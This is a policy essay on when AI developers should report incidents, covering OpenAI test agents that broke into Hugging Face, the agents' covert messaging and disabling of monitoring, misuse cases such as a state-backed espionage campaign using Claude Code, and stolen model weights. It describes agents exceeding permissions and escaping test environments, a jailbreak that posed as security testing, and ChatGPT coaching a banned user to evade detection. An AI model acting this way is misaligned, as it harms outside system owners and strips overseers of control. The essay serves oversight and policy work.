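| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two outside organisations publish theirs |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained access to the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

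In one of the outside reviews, METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that models in other tests had got into a few more. It had found nothing else as severe.

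The early signs matter most for a reporting threshold. An internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorized internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But the managers who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or how the agents were using it, so they fixed the service and restarted the tests.

### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. It injured nobody and was far from catastrophic, so only the law's provision on models that deceive their developer could have covered it, and it was arguable whether even that provision applied.

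Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, faults Governor Newsom for vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one a year later.

A less famous event may fit SB 53 better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents hid this from staff during ordinary work, the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply. The state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met California's threshold or the nearly identical ones in New York and Illinois.

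### Reportable in the EU, at least this time

OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office. In October, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argued in the legal publication Lawfare that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Two gaps could leave a similar incident outside the reporting requirement.

The first is the Act's list of harms. Fischer and Presta think the list arguably does not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it caused none of the four kinds of harm listed. The Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

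The second gap is that the duty to report depends on which model caused the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a company puts a model on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, repeating one of the break-ins and copying some private test data. Sol was presumably already on the market, since OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent, although the attack would have been almost as bad.

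The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, narrows both gaps. It has a separate trigger for cybersecurity breaches, and act legal notes that its duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release.

OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It filed a report on the German wiki that its agents had filled with posts in the spring, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. It did not file one on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

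A report to the AI Office at least gives officials something to follow up. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, says the office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, then asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incomplete information.

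### California's lawsuit

Without a report under SB 53, state officials had to get information in other ways. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, after a group of states wrote to demand an explanation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena about two weeks after OpenAI published its policy on disclosing misalignment.

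California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its title page does not cite SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

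The complaint makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", so the state still has to prove them, and no court has made findings. Some are hardly in dispute, because OpenAI itself has said that it ran the test with reduced safeguards and that staff saw early signs whose importance others missed.

Other claims are contested or untested. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and broke its internal policies. It also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

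There is also disagreement about when OpenAI knew. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August account says that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that the company made the connection the next day while investigating. A reporting clock would start at a different time under each version.

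The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How worrying that is depends on whether the incidents were more like an agent opening a forbidden web page or more like the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator with a short report on each incident could tell which, but the attorney general says he is still trying to find out.

### Other incidents that came out late

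The Hugging Face disclosure was the first of several. One of OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

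Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found that its models had also got into real systems during tests.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September. The company sent them when a model had bypassed someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

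GovAI observes that the public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, but it had contributed almost nothing to what the public knew about the incidents.

### Four grades of losing control

"Loss of control" covers events that deserve very different responses, so it helps to sort them by how far the AI system got and whether anyone could stop it.

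1. **Misbehaviour inside a test built to provoke it.** Researchers give a model a fake chance to switch off its monitor, and it takes the chance. Nothing real has happened, and finding this out was the purpose of the test.
2. **Exceeding permissions but contained.** The agents that left one another messages in May are an example. They broke the rules, but at that point they were still inside OpenAI's systems and OpenAI could stop them.
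3. **Unauthorised action on an outside system, without injury.** Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belong here.
4. **Continued operation that nobody can stop.** An agent might keep running on rented servers after its developer has tried and failed to shut it down. None of the incidents above went this far. OpenAI was able to start halting its agents on the day it noticed them.

The present laws cover these four patterns poorly:

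| Pattern | SB 53 | EU AI Act alone | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a provoking test | No | No | No |
| Contained | Only if the model deceives its developer and catastrophic risk materially increases | No | Probably not |
| Outside system, no injury | Same as above | Arguable | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Cannot be stopped | Only with such deception, or after someone is hurt | Not until a listed harm occurs | Probably, if the agent also broke into a system or copied its own weights |

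The bottom row is the strangest because an agent that nobody can switch off is about the worst thing that could happen in a test, yet under SB 53 its developer could spend weeks trying to stop it without having to tell the state.

### Reporting a crossed boundary

A simpler rule would require a report whenever an AI system gets into, changes or disrupts someone else's computer system without the owner's permission, regardless of harm. California's data-breach law likewise has no risk-of-harm test, and the Sedona Conference's model law treats unauthorised access as a breach even without proof that the intruder took anything.

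The case for copying this is stronger for AI agents than for most lost data. At Hugging Face, the harm was small because the agents were looking for test answers. Their access would also have let them delete customers' models or sell customers' data. Judging the incident by its damage would therefore understate the harm the next one could do.

When an agent breaks into a computer system, there is also somebody to warn, unlike in many AI incidents. The system's owner can change the passwords and look for other damage, but may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face knew it was under attack days before anyone could tell it that the attacker came from OpenAI.

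A reporting duty would also avoid a problem with ordinary hacking law, because it would not require proof that anyone intended the access. Fischer and Presta note that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers.

A 72-hour reporting rule is most useful for incidents that a company would prefer not to announce. In the Hugging Face case, authorities would not have known much sooner, because a deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the incident. For the Medicare portal, the same rule would have cut the delay in notifying authorities from a month to three days.

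It would still miss some cases. Anyone could edit the German wiki, and the State Department's visa form was open to the public, so the agents may have had the owners' permission to use both. OpenAI's criteria for sending notices handle this better because they include harm to a website even when there was no security control to bypass. A law could do the same by covering any action that alters an outside system and that neither the developer nor the user authorised.

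The rule would also miss the May incident, when OpenAI's agents reached the open internet from a sealed test environment, because the boundary they crossed belonged to their developer. If such escapes had been reportable, the state could have learned about the agents some six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A two-line notice might not have helped, since OpenAI's own managers did not understand what was happening. But an official who had received similar notices from three companies might have started asking questions.

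Lowering the threshold to cover every such escape would be excessive for a model that can barely write a working program. It makes more sense for models that can hack, which is where the earlier idea of sensitivity becomes useful. The line could then run as follows:

- Misbehaviour in a provoking test needs only an internal record.
- Contained misbehaviour needs a record too, plus a short notice if a model with dangerous capabilities has escaped its test environment or disabled its monitoring.
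- Unauthorised action on an outside system needs a report to the authority within about 72 hours, and a warning to the owner as soon as possible.
- An agent that its developer cannot stop needs a report at once, before anyone has worked out why.

The last of these resembles one of the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues proposed.

### Would there be too many reports?

Testing alone would probably not produce more reports than the state could handle. If each of OpenAI's 100 notices and 80 losses of control had been reported separately, the state would have received 180 reports, which is an overestimate because many must overlap. The UK's ICO received that many breach reports every four or five days in the GDPR's first year. Each AI report would take longer to understand, but an incident needs only one report however many agents took part, so the 700 agents at Hugging Face would not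 have required 700 reports.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR proposes that companies systematically log every such incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what "motives" drove the agents. This is a sensible way to handle the number of incidents, because a short notice takes little effort and only a few cases get a full investigation.

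The objection is much stronger for agents that the public uses. If ten million people each gave an agent 20 tasks a day, and one task in a million ended with the agent somewhere it should not be, there would be 200 incidents a day. Most would be trivial, such as an agent logging in to a family member's account with a saved password, so individual reports would be useless. The developer could instead group cases that share a cause into one report, as European banks do with small technical failures, and send a separate report only when an agent defeats a security control or causes real disruption.

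### Would it discourage hard testing?

Developers learn what a model can do by giving it difficult tasks with some safeguards off. OpenAI says it ran the July test that way to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. If a company had to report every escape, and each report led to a subpoena, it might choose easier tests or stop looking closely at the results of hard ones.

This worry has some basis. In its complaint, California uses OpenAI's own publications against the company, including its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer who reads that complaint will be reluctant to see similar findings published.

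But the proposed trigger does not penalise testing, because however badly a model behaves inside a well-sealed environment, the developer has no duty to report it. The duty begins when the environment fails, which gives developers a reason to build better ones. OpenAI's agents would have caused much less trouble if they had been stuck on the same impossible tasks with no route to the internet.

Better environments are expensive. OpenAI said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert in the same article suggests that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance. That is a fair objection to detailed security mandates but a weak one to a reporting duty, because a two-page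 notice costs a small company very little to write.

The fear of lawsuits needs a different remedy, such as the safe harbours that GovAI recommends. A state could promise not to use a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still sue over the same events using other evidence. This would be a significant concession because the report may be the best evidence available, but it seems worth making if the state's attorney general would otherwise learn about 80 incidents months later.

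### Where the definitions blur

The Next Web reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure, and the wiki case as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared as research. The public heard about Hugging Face within days of the discovery, but OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything.

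The distinction between security and alignment problems is a bad basis for deciding what to report, because the same agent behaviour can be both. The distinction is reasonable inside a company, where security engineers and alignment researchers have different jobs. Under a reporting rule about crossed boundaries, staff would have to establish whose system the agent touched and whether anyone had authorised it to do so, but they would not first have to agree on what kind of problem it was.

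Those two questions can also be difficult. The agents found login details that somebody had accidentally left on the public internet. Using them to enter another person's account is unauthorised by any normal standard, but a law should say so. When Gemini hacked three companies, an outside lab was running the test, so Google and the lab could each have assumed that the other would report it. The simplest solution is to require each to report unless it has confirmation that the other has filed. If a user instructs an agent to break in, the incident is misuse rather than a loss of control by the developer.

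The agent can also be hard to identify. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network may see only that the attacks came from a rented server. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to the companies behind them, along with rules on which data developers must preserve. Without these, a developer could miss its own agents' break-ins, and the victims would not know whom to ask.

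The most important term to define may be "learning" about an incident. Some OpenAI staff saw the early signs in May, weeks before the people who could have acted understood them. If the reporting clock starts only when senior managers understand what has happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time. If it starts when any employee sees something odd, a company could be in breach because of a junior engineer's unread message. A workable rule would start the clock when anyone responsible for testing, monitoring or security has good reason to think an agent has crossed a boundary, and would require other staff to pass on what they see.

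## Where the line belongs for misuse

Developers could probably report every serious boundary their agents cross in testing without overwhelming whoever receives the reports. Reporting every attempt at misuse would be harder, because people try constantly and mostly fail. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them asked for help with something dangerous, OpenAI would have 9,000 people to report each week, many of them curious, angry or writing fiction.

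A misuse report can also expose a user's private life, because it may quote what that person typed to a chatbot and may go to the police. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, described the company's own experiment.

### From a refused request to completed harm

The adapted breach test still works for misuse if the developer considers how dangerous the capability is, how credible the user is, and whether the model's help went beyond what was freely available. How much each factor matters depends on how far the misuse got.

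If a teenager with no laboratory asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas and the model refuses, an individual report would be nearly worthless. The capability is extremely dangerous, but the teenager got no help and has no means to use it. A refusal is more informative when the user could plausibly carry out the plan. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI then found online activity that matched some of the tactics the user had described (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026).

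Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more worrying refusal. In May 2026, the company's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The scientists may therefore still have received help, and the competitor might not have known about the problem unless Anthropic told it.

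A ban shows that a developer took the misuse seriously, but banned users vary widely. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that high-risk attackers differed from the rest more in orchestration, the ability to get AI agents and tools to work together, than in technical skill.

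Users' stated intentions are a poor guide to credibility. As Anthropic points out, people who openly announce a plan to cause harm are often unsophisticated, while capable ones make their requests look like ordinary science. Better evidence would include access to a suitable laboratory, persistence after a refusal, and efforts to hide who is asking. Even this evidence can mislead, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models may hide their location to use Claude for legitimate work.

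A safeguard failure is more serious because the user gets real help. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to China's public security system, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Banning that user would not fix the weakness, which anyone else could exploit with similar prompts. The failure is therefore worth reporting even if nobody has yet been harmed.

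"Safeguard failure" needs a careful definition, though. Anthropic's filter deliberately let two projects on redesigning toxins go ahead largely unimpeded, because the same research could lead to new painkillers. If a law covered only malfunctioning filters, a developer could avoid reporting by building a permissive one. It would be better to base reporting on the help the model actually gave.

When misuse has already caused harm, the main uncertainty is usually how much the AI contributed. Criminals who used Claude broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Breach laws would require many of those customers to report their losses, but the AI developer may be the first to see that the thefts share a source.

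### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

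The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

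The capability was dangerous, and a state-backed group already attacking real networks is about as credible as a user can be. It is less clear whether the help went beyond what was freely available. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Claude seems to have added little information that was not already public, but it let a few people do the work of a team of experienced hackers, and this labour was its main contribution. A reporting rule should therefore compare what the user did with what they could have done in the same time without the model.

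Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts, warned affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of detection, a regulator would have had a first notice about a week before the investigation ended. The notice would have been incomplete, but it could have prompted other developers to look for users posing as security testers.

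There was good reason to warn defenders quickly, because by September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. An earlier warning might not have slowed the spread much, since publicly available attack software now reproduces a lot of the method, but it would have given defenders more time to prepare.

No US law required Anthropic to report the campaign as an AI incident. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the known harm was far below its catastrophic-risk threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, comes closer to covering such a case.

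### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, a decision that O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. Her conversations included scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC. OpenAI decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which it described to 1130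 NewsRadio as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in the law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Lawsuits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team blocked the recommendation, but OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia is also suing, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).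 Without the full conversations, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers misread them or applied a bad threshold correctly.

The threshold does look bad, mainly because of the word "imminent". The attack was more than seven months away when OpenAI banned the account, so even a reviewer who knew it would happen the following February could have decided that it was not imminent. Canada's breach test doesn't require harm to be imminent. The phone company that gave a woman's address to her violent ex-partner would have to report the breach whether he was likely to turn up that night or the next year.

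She also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes one of its replies: "You can still be twisted." If this reporting is right, the case involved a safeguard failure as well as a missed police referral.

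### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company found it now. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use.

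Some of this work began several months before the letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its referral criteria before the shooting. If it did, reviewing recent bans under the new criteria might have brought the account back to its attention. Any company that lowers a referral threshold should review its recent cases this way, or at least the most serious ones.

The formal threshold has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If that wording now covers an attack seven months away, "imminent" no longer has its ordinary meaning. OpenAI could drop the word and use urgency to decide how quickly to contact the police. A threat to attack a school tomorrow needs a phone call, while signs of a vaguer plan could go to a specialist police unit within a few days.

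That same month, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, as reported in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no outcomes and no figure for an earlier quarter, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on this work in early 2027.

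### Police and regulators need different reports

Police referrals can't be combined into totals because each concerns a particular person, and officers need to know who that user is, where they are and why the company thinks the danger is real. Telling the police only that ChatGPT had 40 potentially violent users in Canada would not have protected anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

A company can warn potential victims only if it can tell who or where they are. In the espionage case, Anthropic could see which organisations the group was attacking and warn them. If a user talks about shooting people without naming a place, the police can still visit the user, but the company doesn't know whom to warn.

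A safety regulator mainly needs to know what help the model gave, how the user got past the safeguards and whether others could do the same. It seldom needs the user's name for this. Anthropic published its biology cases without identifying the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It explained that it was not accusing them of intending harm and that naming them could put them at risk.

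Companies can also combine many of their reports to regulators into totals. OpenAI could give a regulator the number of users it banned for planning violence, how many of them it referred to the police and how many came back under another account. A high return rate would reveal a weakness in its bans without exposing anyone's conversations.

The Tumbler Ridge case could have justified both kinds of report. The police needed the name of a user who might be planning a shooting. A regulator needed to know that ChatGPT was apparently coaching a banned user on how to avoid detection, and could have asked OpenAI to fix that without learning who she was.

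### Privacy and false accusations

Planned attacks are rare, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning serious violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others would flag 81 planners and about 9,000 innocent people. If human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, the company would refer about 73 planners and 90 innocent people to the police. The reviewers would also have read the private conversations of about 9,000 innocent people.

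Referring 90 innocent people might be acceptable for a chance to stop 73 attacks, depending on what the police do. A quiet visit from an officer trained in mental health is very different from an armed raid. Futurism raises the possibility of swatting, in which someone impersonates an enemy and types threats into ChatGPT so that police raid the enemy's home. Fear of a referral could also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, including people who would never act on those thoughts and might have accepted help.

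Police can be more dangerous to some users than those users are to the public. Anthropic found state security bodies in several countries using Claude to monitor dissidents. A law requiring developers to refer suspicious users to the users' local police could help those same bodies find dissidents. A safer law would require referrals only to police in the country that passed it, and let developers decide when to contact police elsewhere.

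정 (2026), a Korean lawyer writing in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that a company may face a negligence claim if it does not report a user and a privacy claim if it does. A company that looks for dangerous conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that never looks. Legal protection for good-faith referrals would reduce the first problem. Addressing the second requires a duty to monitor for at least the most serious misuse, because otherwise companies will have a reason to look less.

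### Where the line could run

| What happened | Tell the safety regulator | Tell the police or potential victims |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Totals, plus a short notice if a capable user sought help that could cause mass casualties | Only if the user poses a credible danger to someone |
| The developer banned a user who sought dangerous help | Totals, plus a notice if the user belonged to an organised group or used a new method | If the user seems to be planning serious violence, even if it isn't imminent |
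| A safeguard failed and the user got real help | Within about 72 hours if the help could contribute to severe harm, otherwise one report for each weakness | As above, and warn any known targets |
| Someone suffered harm | Once a link to the model is reasonably likely, with small frauds grouped together | The police if it looks like a serious crime, and any victims who may not know |

The exception for refused requests should be narrow. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting all 35 would have cast suspicion on many scientists for little benefit. A notice about the chikungunya platform would have been worthwhile because the work was dangerous, the users were capable, and another company's model could have given them the help Claude refused.

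Overload is manageable if most attempts are reported only in totals. Even a separate report on each of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied would have meant about 16 reports a week. A specialist body can receive far more. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But child abuse images are usually easier to recognise than a plan for violence, so police could not handle vague threats at anything like that rate.

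Waiting for mass harm would avoid most false accusations but also remove most of the benefit of reporting. SB 53's catastrophic-risk trigger would have excluded the espionage campaign, the chikungunya request and the shooting, which killed eight victims. If ChatGPT contributed to a similar shooting in France, the EU's ten-day reporting deadline could apply, but only after the deaths. Under the break-even formula, much earlier reports are worthwhile for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that could help someone start an epidemic.

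The reporting clock should start when a human reviewer has good reason to think the case meets the threshold. If it started with every automated flag, a developer might have thousands of clocks running at once. The law would also need a time limit for reviewing the most serious flags, or a company could delay its reports by employing too few reviewers.

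## Where the line belongs for stolen model weights

A developer can refuse a dangerous request or ban the person who made it, but only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer seeing how it is used.

Weight theft is the AI incident most like a data breach. A developer whose weights were stolen would start with the questions Canada's regulator asks about lost data: who has it, whether they can read it, and whether the company has recovered it.

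### What a thief can do with a copy

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model or a customer database. MGM's stolen guest data, for example, went back on sale. But customers can make stolen data less useful by canceling their cards and changing their passwords, while a developer can't change anything in the thief's copy of a model.

The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, by retraining it or by deleting the software that blocks harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published weights, but possibly without any of the precautions. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to filter dangerous material out of the training data than one that plans to publish them.

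Harm may come long after the theft, and investigators may never connect the two. Malware written by a stolen model can look just like malware written by a person or another model. Developers can put identifying patterns in the weights to help recognise a copy, but making those patterns survive a thief's changes is an unsolved problem.

### Sensitivity falls as free models catch up

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of how to protect model weights. The study excluded models that anyone can download, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. If a thief broke into a bank and copied a free model installed there, the bank would have to worry about the break-in but not the copied model.

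The sensitivity of a private model's weights depends on what the model can do, with its safeguards removed, that free models can't. That gap is fairly small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best private models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say downloadable models are helping China catch up with the United States. Suppose thieves steal a model in March that is eight months ahead of free models. The copy can still do as much damage in December, but by then anyone could do the same with a free download, so the theft adds little to the danger.

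Past leaks fit this pattern. By RAND's count, one or perhaps two leading models had permanently leaked by 2024. One was a Meta language model, which leaked in 2023, and the other was from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. Few people would bother to steal either model now.

There are exceptions. If the developers of free models filter dangerous biology out of their training data, a stolen model could keep its lead in that subject long after losing it in everything else. A thief could also train the model further.

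A state may steal model weights simply to gain a lead in AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI developers, focuses mainly on a company that is close to automating its own AI research. A rival government that stole such a company's model could use it to build better ones, so its advantage might grow with time. That could matter a great deal to the country the model was stolen from, but it would not count as harm under any law that applies only after an injury has occurred.

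### How likely is misuse?

Ordinary data breaches often have innocent explanations, such as an email to the wrong customer. An innocent explanation is less likely when model weights leave a secure system, because a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes of storage and people rarely copy that much by mistake. Accidental leaks are still possible. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code and blamed human error in packaging a release. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not expose the model's weights.

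A thief's lack of computers is only weak reassurance. RAND found that someone with stolen weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a model like those of 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A teenager with a laptop couldn't run a model that size, but a criminal group could rent the machines or break into someone else's.

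How much of the model the thief took also matters, since a model missing a third of its layers is not much use. But the size of the stolen file can mislead, because the thief may have compressed the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how compression makes a model easier to smuggle out of a data centre. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model takes nearly 12 days to copy. Compressed to a tenth of its size, it would take about 28 hours. A developer that sees 100 gigabytes leave its network may therefore have lost a tenth of the model or a compressed version of all of it.

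### When encryption helps

Some breach laws excuse a company from reporting the loss of an encrypted laptop if the key wasn't lost with it. A rule on stolen weights could similarly treat a theft more lightly if the thief took an encrypted file but not the key.

A reporting rule should not exempt all encrypted weights, however. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Even if every stored file is encrypted, a thief who reaches the chips while the model is running could take a readable copy. "Confidential computing" reduces this risk by processing the data inside a protected part of the hardware, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the commercial versions. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection, and the manufacturers' security claims don't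 cover physical attacks. The rule should therefore depend on both whether the thief's copy was encrypted and whether the thief could have reached the keys.

Encryption is more useful for stolen model weights than for stolen medical records because weights lose their value sooner. If the key leaks two years after the theft, the model will probably be no better than the free ones available by then, but a patient's diagnosis will still be sensitive.

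### From a failed break-in to a usable copy

| What happened | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Intruders failed to reach the weights | Totals, plus a short notice if they got into the systems around them |
| Someone gained access but copied nothing | Within 72 hours if they could have altered the weights, or used a model that the developer restricts because it is dangerous |
| Someone took part of the weights | Within 72 hours, or as a full copy if the file could be a compressed model |
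| Someone took a full encrypted copy but not the keys | Within 72 hours, and again at once if the keys may have leaked |
| Someone took a full usable copy | A short notice within 24 hours |
| The model copied its own weights out of the developer's systems | A short notice within 24 hours |

A failed intrusion can still be informative if the attackers nearly succeeded. If they reached the last server before the weights, for example, a warning could help other developers. Big companies also face constant attempts to guess their passwords, but reporting the number of these attempts is enough.

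Access without copying covers two different events. In the first, an intruder gets into the system that stores the weights and could change them. A hidden change might make a coding model insert security flaws into its customers' software, which could do more harm than a stolen copy. In the second, someone uses the model without permission but has no access to the weights.

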